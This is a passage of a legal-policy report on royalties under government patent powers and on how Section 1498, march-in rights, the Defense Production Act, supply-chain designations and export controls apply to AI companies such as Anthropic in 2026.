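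Savings from using the invention itself are harder to measure. Gargoyles' expert estimated that its glasses could have saved the Army $47 million to $360 million in medical costs. The judge dismissed the figures as speculative. The expert had also compared the glasses with no eye protection, when the right comparison was with the next best glasses. In the SecurityPoint case, fewer injuries and lower staffing needs influenced the rate, according to JD Supra's *Historic $130M Patent Infringement Award*. But the judge considered what a buyer would have paid for those benefits and did not award their full value.

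An owner can in principle ask for lost profits instead of a royalty. In *Tektronix* (1977), the court required the "strictest proof" that the owner would have made the sales and kept the profits. Gargoyles failed because it could not show that it had the capacity to supply the Army, or that the Army would have chosen its glasses over another design the Army was developing. The Federal Circuit said lost profits should be available against the government in at least some cases, but left open how strictly an owner must prove them.

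A drug company might have a stronger claim to lost profits than Gargoyles did. If it already supplied the government and no other drug worked as well, it could easily show that it would have made the sales. Whether a court would then award its full lost profits matters because they could equal everything the government had saved.

If a case lasts long enough, interest can exceed the royalty. The award to Hughes stood at $114 million in 1997, when the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeal court (Los Angeles Times, *Hughes Patent Case Sent Back to Appeals Court*). Hughes won again in April 1998, and the government again asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Department of Justice, 1998). Hughes received $154 million in 1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Hughes Collects From U.S. in Patent Case*). The royalty was only about $36 million, so interest must account for most of the payment.

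Courts have used different interest rates. According to GAO, a 1976 decision replaced a flat rate of 4 percent with rates that rose to 7.5 percent for the early 1970s. Hughes received 7.5 percent at first, then 8.5 percent, and from 1980 the rate that the government pays on overpaid taxes. Gargoyles received only the rate on one-year Treasury bills, because the judge accepted that a company waiting for money from the US government bears no risk. But a small company can't borrow at the government's rate, so the Treasury bill rate may not fully compensate it for the wait.

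### Canada's 4 percent and Germany's

Canada's Commissioner of Patents had to set royalties that gave patent owners "due reward for the research leading to the invention". According to Eastman, that wording led the commissioner to count only research spending from before the patent was granted, which produced a royalty of 4 percent of the licensee's sales.

Owners complained with good reason that this was too low. Clinical trials are a large part of the cost of a new drug, and the commissioner ignored any that took place after the grant. The 4 percent rate also applied to the price of the generic copy. In 1983 generics cost about half as much as the originals, so the payment was about 2 percent of the original's price.

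Eastman later wrote that Parliament wanted Canadians to pay their international share of the cost of developing new medicines, but no more. He was describing the law after 1987, but the same standard can be used to judge the earlier royalty. His commission had estimated that drug companies spent about 10 percent of their worldwide sales on research. At that rate, Canadians' share of research costs would have been about $10 for every $100 of original drugs that a copy replaced, but the patent owner received about $2. The 14 percent royalty that the commission recommended would have raised this to about $7. The patent commissioner could defend the lower royalty on the ground that Parliament had asked for the lowest possible price.

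The compulsory licence for Merck's HIV drug, Isentress, had already ended when Germany's Federal Patent Court set the fee for it on November 21, 2017. German law requires a payment that is appropriate in the circumstances and reflects the economic value of the licence. The court set the fee at 4 percent of sales, according to Mayer Brown's *German Federal Patent Court Determines License Fee For A Compulsory License* (2017). The patent owner, Shionogi, had suggested 10 percent.

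The two rates are the same, but the German payment was more generous because Merck was selling its own branded drug rather than a cheap copy.

### Terms that no agency has had to set

Under the Bayh-Dole Act, a march-in licence must be on "terms that are reasonable under the circumstances". No agency has ever marched in, so nobody has had to decide what those terms are. The Act does not set a royalty rate or a rule for dividing the money between a university and its exclusive licensee.

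Public funding might reduce the payment. In *§ 1498*, a guide that favours government use, Adamczyk, Lewis and Morrison (2021) say that a court setting compensation under Section 1498 can subtract what the government spent on developing the invention. An agency could apply the same reasoning to a march-in. But the grant may have paid only for the laboratory work, and a company like Larkfield may have spent much more on turning the result into a product. An agency that marched in because of a high price would also have to keep the royalty low enough for the new licensee to charge less.

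### One drug, five payments

Suppose a patent owner sells a million packs of its drug a year at $100 each, and a generic company can sell copies for $20 a pack. For the American calculations, suppose also that the government buys all million packs from the generic company, and that the patent owner's cost is $20 a pack. The table shows what the patent owner would receive for one year.

| Method | Calculation | Payment |
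|---|---|---|
| Canada's royalty on the price of the copy | 4% of $20 million | $0.8 million |
| Germany's royalty, if the licensee charges the original price | 4% of $100 million | $4 million |
| An American royalty like Leesona's, on the price of the copy | 10% of $20 million | $2 million |
| Half of the government's savings | 50% of $80 million | $40 million |
| The owner's lost profits | $80 on each of a million packs | $80 million |

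In this example, the price the royalty is based on matters more than the rate. Raising the rate from 4 to 10 percent multiplies the payment by two and a half, but applying the same rate to a $100 pack instead of a $20 pack multiplies it by five. A royalty set as a percentage of the copy's price also shrinks when the competitor lowers that price. A fixed sum per pack, like SecurityPoint's 2 cents a passenger, would avoid this.

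The rate can matter more than the base. In Leesona's case, the government and the court disagreed more about the rate than about the base. Judges may also lower the rate when the base is large, as in the Hughes case, so an American court might not apply 10 percent to the $100 price.

Deciding which price to use can also be difficult. In *Saulnier v. United States*, a dispute over aircraft canopies, the average cost was $2,529 by the government's figures and $6,282 by the owner's, while the Air Force's stock list included a canopy at $994. The court rejected both averages because the more expensive canopies included improvements unrelated to the patent.

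The bottom half of the table suggests that the American awards are a poor guide to payments for drug patents. Eagle Picher's price was only about 18 percent below Leesona's, so 10 percent of the price and half of the savings came to similar amounts. When a copy costs a fifth as much as the original, the first method gives $2 million and the second $40 million, so a judge could no longer use one to confirm the other.

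No award for a drug patent seems to show which figure a court would prefer. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of Government Use of Patented Pharmaceuticals* (1989) found no such award, and predicted that a court would estimate a market licence fee and take the savings into account. Under the more recent Moderna settlement, the company's extra payment could be about 16 percent of what the government paid for each disputed dose if Section 1498 does not protect the company. But Moderna agreed to that payment for a case where the ordinary patent rules apply, and a court setting compensation under Section 1498 need not follow it.

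If a court awarded the full lost profits, the government would pay $20 million for the copies and $80 million to the owner, as much as the original drug would have cost. That is unlikely after *Leesona*, where the court treated the savings as an upper limit and thought the government would have paid less. Adamczyk and colleagues are therefore probably right that the government would normally save money, but how much is very uncertain.

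### What should the payment do?

Some people would base the payment on an invention's medical value. A drug that saves many lives would then earn more than one that barely improves on an existing treatment, which would encourage companies to develop more useful drugs. But a cure may be worth more to patients than any government could pay, and if the owner received its full value, the public would gain little from the override. The figure would be more realistic if the drug were compared with the next best treatment, the kind of comparison the *Gargoyles* judge said the expert should have made. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the benefit between the owner and the public.

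Another approach is to repay the cost of research, which must include an allowance for the risk of failure. If each attempt to develop a drug costs $100 million and one in ten succeeds, a company has to earn $1 billion from the successful drug to break even. Adamczyk and colleagues say that American courts already treat risk-adjusted development costs plus a reasonable profit, spread over the life of the patent, as the minimum payment. Canada's 4 percent royalty fell well short of this because it left out later research.

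But such a payment rewards spending rather than results, so a company could earn more from a wasteful project than from a brilliant discovery that cost little. The company also keeps the spending records, and a court would have to decide which failures to count and how much of the total one country should pay.

Matching a market licence avoids most of these calculations, because a judge can look at what companies have agreed to pay. This works well if the owner has already licensed similar companies, but badly for an expensive drug. No owner would willingly let a competitor sell a copy at a fifth of the price in return for 10 percent of that lower price; it would demand nearly all of its lost profits. A judge who takes a lower rate from ordinary licences is probably relying on deals in which the licensee was not going to undercut the owner so severely.

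A market licence is therefore a reasonable measure of the payment for Leesona's batteries, where the cheaper supplier charged only a little less. For a drug with a very cheap copy, research cost plus an allowance for risk is easier to defend as a minimum payment, although a court would have to rely heavily on the owner's accounts.

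## Which parts of an AI system the patent powers reach

Canada's generic drug companies could buy a patented drug's ingredient abroad once they had a licence, but a company with a licence for every patent on a leading AI model would have nowhere to buy the model. The model's most valuable part is its weights, a file of numbers produced in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so the companies with the strongest models keep their weights secret.

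In the US, patents, copyright and trade secret law protect different parts of an AI system, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide written by the law firm Sidley Austin. The table compares these protections with what Section 1498 would allow.

| Part | Main protection in the US | What Section 1498 allows the government | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
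| Patented methods and chips | Patents | To use them, or have a contractor use them | Know-how, and a factory for the chips |
| Source code | Copyright and secrecy | To copy it | The code, if the company has never supplied it |
| Model weights | Secrecy, and possibly copyright | To copy them, if copyright applies | The file |
| Training data | Copyright in the works it contains, secrecy for the collection | To copy the works | The company's collection |
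| Unpublished training methods | Secrecy | Nothing | The methods |
| Computers | Ordinary ownership | Nothing | The machines |
| Staff | Employment contracts | Nothing | Their knowledge and cooperation |

### Patented methods and chips

Section 1498(a) would let an agency or its contractor use a patented way of training or running a model and leave the owner to claim payment. It also covers patented chips, and Section 1498(e) covers protected chip layouts, known as mask works. A chip designer therefore could not stop the government from ordering a copy of its chip, though the manufacturer would still have to work out how to make it.

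It is uncertain how many AI patents are valid. Nobody can patent an abstract idea, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* the Federal Circuit held that this rules out patents that apply generic machine learning to a new field without improving the machine learning itself. The patent office has been more permissive, and in a 2025 decision it refused to exclude AI inventions as a category.

Even a valid patent reveals much less than a competitor would want. Chambers describes a case in which the patent office's appeal board accepted a description of the model's type, inputs, outputs and training method. Inventors do not have to submit their training data. Another company could use such a patent to train a similar model at its own expense, but could not reproduce the original weights.

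Companies may also choose not to patent their best ideas. GAO cites a researcher who estimates that only half of firms doing research and development patent their innovations, and who says that some avoid patenting the most important ones because patents expire. Musser (2026) argues in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that progress in AI comes more from better data, huge spending on computers, management and know-how than from inventions a company could define in a patent application. If that is right, a government could override every AI patent and still be unable to build a leading model.

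### Source code and Section 1498(b)

Section 1498(b) of the U.S. Code treats copyrights much as Section 1498(a) treats patents. If an agency infringes a copyright, or a contractor does so for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States. Unlike a patent owner, a copyright owner is entitled to at least the minimum damages in the Copyright Act, normally $750 a work. Copyright owners generally cannot claim compensation for infringements that occurred more than three years before they sue.

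People write source code, so copyright protects it if it is original. An agency could copy a company's program, or have a contractor copy it, and owe only money. Both parts of Section 1498 limit what an owner can do about government use, but neither obliges a company to hand over anything, so a company that keeps its code on its own computers can usually prevent the use.

The government may not need the power for code. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so a second contractor can write its own software for the same job. In *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court even held that Google's reuse of code from a Java programming interface was fair use, which is copying the law permits without the owner's consent.

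### Does copyright cover model weights?

No US court has directly decided whether copyright protects model weights. Chambers and Musser both doubt that it does, because copyright requires a human author and an automatic mathematical process produces the weights.

Copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, because nobody at the AI company decides what any of them will be. The company could reply that its engineers chose the data, designed the model and adjusted the training, and that photographers own the copyright in their pictures even though they also rely on a machine. A photographer, though, decides what the picture will look like. An original selection of data can earn a thin copyright, but it covers only the selection and not the individual numbers. Patents are unlikely to protect the weights either, because US law doesn't allow patents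 on bare numbers.

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a separate right that protects investment in databases. It is unclear whether a model's weights qualify. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* points out that a database needs a systematic or methodical arrangement. Anyone can find a number in a file of weights with a simple search, but the number means nothing to a person. But the EU's highest court has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

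Section 1498 would give the government less power over weights if copyright does not cover them. If copyright does cover them, an agency that already has a copy could give it to a contractor, and the company's copyright claim would be for money only. Without copyright, the company would rely on its contracts and on trade secret law, neither of which Section 1498 covers.

### When the government uses a company's secrets

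The leading case on government use of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. Congress then let the EPA use one company's data to assess a competitor's product, and disclose much of the data to the public. Monsanto argued that this was a taking.

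The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret if state law treats it as property. The owner's right to exclude others is central to that property, so an owner loses it once others can use the secret, even if the information is still useful to the owner. But whether the EPA had to pay depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law promised nothing. Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy, so there was no taking.
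- From then until September 30, 1978, the law guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose trade secrets or use them for competitors. Breaking that guarantee would be a taking unless Monsanto received adequate compensation through the law's arbitration system.
- From October 1, 1978, the law warned companies how the EPA might use their data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell its products, so there was no taking.

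Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about public disclosure of the earliest data. She pointed out that a general criminal law already barred officials from revealing trade secrets.

Even if there was a taking, Monsanto could not stop it. A lower court had ordered the EPA not to use or disclose the data, but the Supreme Court threw out the order because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Competitors would benefit most directly, but this did not matter either, because Congress had a public purpose in increasing competition.

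So a trade secret owner, like a patent owner under Section 1498, may have a claim for money but no injunction. But Monsanto had already handed over its data, and the decision gave the EPA no power to demand secrets. An agency that wants a company's weights needs another law that lets it obtain them, and the Fifth Amendment then determines whether it has to pay.

A company that gave its weights to a federal testing laboratory under a law promising secrecy would have a strong claim if the laboratory passed them to a competitor. The claim would be much weaker if Congress had required the company to submit the weights before selling the model and had warned that agencies might share them. Musser reports that some scholars think the lack of a secrecy promise defeats the claim, while others think the government cannot make a company give up its property in exchange for a licence. Governments can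 also sometimes take property in an emergency without paying.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the federal appeal court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to reveal their formulas without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Musser says this is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets.

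### xAI's challenge to California

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is making a takings argument about training data in a lawsuit it filed on December 29, 2025, against a California law known as AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources, its amount and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. According to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*, the company compares its secrets to the formula for Coca-Cola, and the law's supporters compare the summary to an "ingredient label".

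On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had not identified any. It had not claimed, for instance, that its datasets were unique or its methods of cleaning data distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI came closer with its free speech argument, which the judge thought had a "distinct possibility" of winning.

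xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so Bernal's order is still the latest ruling. Developers must keep publishing the summaries in the meantime. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for xAI, so it may not settle whether the law takes anyone's property.

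Bernal's order would not much help a government that wanted a company's weights. xAI lost on this point because it was vague about its secrets, but a company can identify its weights exactly. California also asks only for a summary of the training data. A government order to hand over the weights, or all the training data, would be much easier to describe as a taking.

### Why march-in reaches so little of AI

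Federal money has paid for many computing inventions. GAO found that 13,720 of the patents filed from 2000 to 2024 that disclose federal funding, or about a tenth of them, were for computer technology. But computer technology is much broader than AI, and the count does not show how many of these inventions a leading model uses.

March-in could still matter for individual inventions. If university researchers used a federal grant to invent a much cheaper way to train models and licensed it exclusively to one company, the funding agency could require licences for competitors, provided one of the four statutory conditions applied.

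The Bayh-Dole Act does not reach most of the work on leading models because private companies mainly pay for it themselves. When an agency buys access to a finished model, its payments do not turn the company's earlier inventions into subject inventions. The Act does not always cover federally funded AI research either. GAO notes that "other transaction agreements", which the Defense Department uses as a flexible alternative to ordinary contracts and grants, may fall outside it. The department would then have only the patent rights it had negotiated.

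Even if a federal grant paid for an entire model, march-in would cover only the inventions in it. The weights are probably not an invention, and O'Connor notes that march-in does not force anyone to disclose know-how. An agency that wants the weights of a model it is paying for should ask for them in the funding agreement.

### A second contractor for the same model

Suppose the US Army plans vehicle repairs with a model made by a company called Norwell. The model runs on Norwell's computers, and soldiers send it questions over a network. After a dispute over price, the Army wants another contractor, Tate, to run the same model.

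Under Section 1498, the Army could immediately authorize Tate to use Norwell's patents and to copy any of Norwell's software or manuals that the Army already had. But Tate would not have the weights, so it could not run Norwell's model. It could only apply Norwell's patented methods to a different model, perhaps one whose weights anyone can download. That might be good enough for planning repairs.

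Even if a federal grant had funded one of Norwell's patented inventions, march-in would add almost nothing, because the government's free licence would already let Tate use the invention for the Army. March-in would help only if Tate also wanted to sell to private customers.

If Canada's system had covered AI as well as food and medicines, Tate would have obtained its patent licences almost automatically and known the royalty in advance. But it would still have needed a supplier for Norwell's secret weights, as drug makers needed foreign suppliers for ingredients, and nobody could lawfully sell it those weights. The closest substitute is distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Musser says this can recreate a model's behaviour for far less money. However, Tate would need to ask Norwell's model many questions, and a patent licence would not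 stop Norwell from cutting off Tate's access.

In Germany, Tate would first have to negotiate with Norwell and then show that the public interest required a licence. Sanofi failed to show this for Praluent because patients had equivalent drugs, and Tate would have the same difficulty if other companies' models could plan repairs. The German government could avoid both steps by ordering the use itself under Section 13. Either way, Tate would get only permission to use patents, and unlike Merck, which was already making Isentress, it would have no product.

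If Norwell has instead installed the model on the Army's own computers, for instance because the work is secret, the Army has the weights and could let Tate run them. If copyright covers the weights, Norwell's copyright claim would be against the United States, for money. But Norwell could also sue the government for breach of contract if the contract limited who could run the model, and it could claim a taking of its trade secret. It might also sue Tate over the trade secret, and Section 1498 would not protect Tate from that claim. The Army would avoid most of these problems if it had bought the right to use a second contractor from the start.

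Tate would also need suitable computers and people who understood the model. The blogger jhallard, who used to work at a leading AI company, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that success depends heavily on a few researchers and on unwritten judgements. In the conflict the post imagines, a model the government seizes is no longer among the best within three months, which is plausible given how often companies release better models. Falling behind matters less where an older model is adequate, as jhallard accepts is true of some military work. Changing how the model behaves, for instance so that it stops refusing certain requests, would take more expertise than running it.

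None of the four regimes can make Norwell's engineers work for Tate, but Tate can try to hire them. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade secret law forbids the engineers to bring confidential files, but a former employer may struggle to prove that a competitor has benefited from its secrets. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI staff, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Hiring is probably a more useful way for Tate to get know-how than any of the patent powers.

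### A royalty with no sales

If Tate used Norwell's patents, a court would have to decide what the government owed. Canada and Germany set drug royalties as a percentage of the licensee's sales. But the Army does not sell its repair plans, and if soldiers ran the software themselves, there would be no sales on which to base a royalty.

The royalty could be based on Tate's fee, but much of that fee would probably pay for computing. Suppose Tate charges $10 million a year, of which $8 million is for computing. A 5 percent royalty would be $500,000 on the whole fee but $100,000 on the remaining $2 million. The court had a similar problem with Hughes's satellite patent.

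The court could instead set a fixed royalty per question, like SecurityPoint's royalty per passenger. It could start from Norwell's own price per question, but that price also covers computers, staff and support, so the court would have to estimate how much of it was for the patented methods.

The payment for a trade secret could be much larger. The Supreme Court described Monsanto's possible loss as the fall in the market value of its data. If Tate kept Norwell's weights secret and ran them only for the Army, Norwell might lose little more than the Army's business. If the weights leaked, Norwell could lose most of the model's value, because any company with enough computers could offer the same service.

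### How Section 1498 can protect an AI company

The same statute can protect an AI company that works for the government. Suppose the Army orders a new model from Norwell, and the contract includes the broad consent clause. If Norwell uses another company's patented training method to build the model, the patent owner has to sue the United States and cannot stop the work.

Section 1498(b) could similarly protect Norwell from copyright suits by authors and publishers. Chambers notes that the United States has no compulsory licence for training AI on copyrighted works. But if the Army ordered a model trained on particular engineering manuals and consented to the copying, the publishers could sue only the government, so Section 1498(b) would work much like a compulsory licence for that project.

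Norwell would not need this protection if the training was fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. The judge in one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also held that downloading and keeping pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion. If a contractor unlawfully copied 100,000 books for the government and with its consent, the minimum damages of $750 a book would come to $75 million. Taxpayers would pay unless the contract required the contractor to reimburse the government.

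The protection has limits. The standard consent clauses in federal contracts mention only patents, so Norwell would need separate consent, express or implied, to infringe copyright. The copying must also be for the government. If Norwell had trained a model for the public and only later sold access to the Army, it would be hard to argue that the training was government work. And because Section 1498 does not cover trade secrets, a competitor could still sue Norwell in the ordinary courts for using stolen weights, even on a project the Army ordered.

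## The powers the US government has turned on AI companies

No patent power would let the US government make Norwell run its model for the Army on terms Norwell had refused. In 2026 the government tried using other laws against AI companies, mainly Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, then excluded the company from military work, and in June made it withdraw two models from the market.

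### An ultimatum over contract terms

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. The contract it signed with Anthropic ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to make all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use."

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday to agree. Otherwise he would use the Defense Production Act to compel it, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Officials also warned that they might cancel the contract or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) noted that using the Act seemed at odds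 with declaring the company a risk, since the first treated Claude as essential to national defence and the second as a danger.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the Act contains two compulsory powers. The **priority** power lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders. An AI company, for example, would have to answer the military's requests before those of other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody disputed it in Anthropic's case.

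The **allocation** power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. During the Korean War the government used it to ration metals such as aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein groups it with the power to make a company accept and perform a contract it doesn't want. The courts have hardly tested either power, and James Baker, a former military appeals judge, found that the government has barely used allocation since the Korean War.

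The president must consider a Title I order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two more findings: that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. These findings make sense for copper, but it is harder to call Claude scarce, because Anthropic can serve another customer without taking it away from anyone. The computers that run Claude may be in short supply, though.

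Whether the government could have compelled Anthropic depends on what it wanted. Rozenshtein considers two possible demands.

The milder demand was for the same model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that the product had not changed, because Claude would have the same weights and abilities. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service, and that it sells unrestricted Claude to nobody. The regulations normally let Anthropic reject an order from a buyer that won't accept its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The allocation power also lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favours the government, while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

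The other demand would have been that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove limits learned in training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of officials who claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The government's best reply is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item.

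Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act is a stronger basis for compulsion than the law the FBI relied on, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something it fundamentally opposes. Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are speech, though this is unsettled.

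The distinction between new terms and a new product is convincing, but an order for new terms, though easier to defend, might not give the military what it wants, because a model trained to refuse certain requests could keep refusing them after the contract changed.

Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, was more doubtful about both demands. He told AP that the government had never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or make it produce something it considered unsafe.

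The Act would be more useful than Section 1498 in the Army's dispute with Norwell. It could put the Army first in the queue and perhaps force Norwell to renew the contract, so Norwell's own engineers would keep the model running. Giving the weights to Tate would be much harder to justify, because Norwell has never sold them to anyone.

### The Act after September 2026

The government never issued the order. It dropped the threat within days and turned to the supply-chain laws instead.

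Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to December 11. The president signed the law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. These powers were still in force in early December, but would expire within days unless Congress extended them again.

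A House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. Representative Davidson of Ohio also offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The limit might not protect an AI company well, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

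The administration has recently used the Act mostly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

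### The supply-chain designation

On February 27, the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do any business with it. Two of those contractors, Amazon and Google, supplied the computing Anthropic needed to operate.

Two laws let the government exclude a risky supplier. One applies to Defense Department contracts and gives the supplier no notice. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, can apply more broadly, but it normally gives the supplier 30 days' notice, a chance to respond and a right to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The only publicly known use of either law had been against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties.

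In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) argued that Congress wrote these laws for hostile sabotage, usually by foreign companies, and that a limit in a contract the department had read and signed was not sabotage. They also thought the government's conduct undermined its case. Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using Claude, and American forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after the ban. The department could instead have let the contract end and bought from a competitor.

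They did accept that the department had a real worry. A supplier that can restrict how the military uses its product during an operation is a weak point, whatever its motives.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In northern California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on March 26, less than a month after the designation. In August she found the designation to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also criticises the government's evidence, describing the record as "slim".

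In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a separate determination that Hegseth had made on March 3 under the Supply Chain Security Act (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

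On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the determination, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions". The majority thought weighing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

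The forecast by Endrias and Rozenshtein was right in California and wrong in Washington. The two rulings concern different statutes and can both stand, but the judges approached the same dispute very differently. Lin looked at why the government had acted, whereas the majority in Washington mainly asked whether the government's fear was reasonable. The Washington approach gives a company little protection if officials have a plausible worry but also want to punish the company.

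On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

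### The export-control order in June

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1. Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad or share with foreigners, but here they took both models off the market for 19 days.

The episode is hard to reconcile with the administration's stated policy. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

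That description seems fair if a company expects an export order for releasing a model without approval. But one order and one request don't show how often the government would intervene, or on what grounds. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

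### Asking for the rights in a contract

The government can avoid most of these legal problems by writing what it wants into a contract. An "any lawful use" term lets the military decide how to use a model within the law, but it does not by itself give the military the weights or let a second contractor run the model.

It can also be hard to tell from the wording how much a company has conceded. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced a classified contract with limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that resembled Anthropic's. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that the published terms might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because they depend on laws and policies that the government can change. If OpenAI's limits were as strict as Anthropic's, the government was punishing Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI.

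Ownership is another subject of negotiation. *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (Maxwell, 2026) describes regulators rushing to adapt to changing data ownership requirements as contractors start using generative AI.

A company can refuse contract terms, at least in principle, but the September ruling makes refusal riskier. The Pentagon may now be able to exclude the company from other contractors' defence work as well as decline to buy from it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this point in its request for a rehearing.

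### How these tools differ from the patent powers

| Power | What the government obtains | Who decides | What it must show | Who is paid | Which court can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section 1498** | Use of a patented invention or copyrighted work | The agency | That the use is for the government and has its consent | The owner | None, though the Court of Federal Claims sets the payment |
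| **March-in rights** | A licence for another company | The agency that funded the research | One of four statutory conditions | The owner | The Court of Federal Claims |
| **Defense Production Act, Title I** | Priority for its orders, or a contract the company must perform | The president, or an agency acting for him | A national defence need, with further findings about scarcity | The company, under the contract | A federal district court |
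| **Supply-chain designation** | Nothing from the company, which it excludes | The defence secretary | A supply-chain risk that milder measures would not solve | Nobody | The D.C. Circuit or a district court, depending on the statute |
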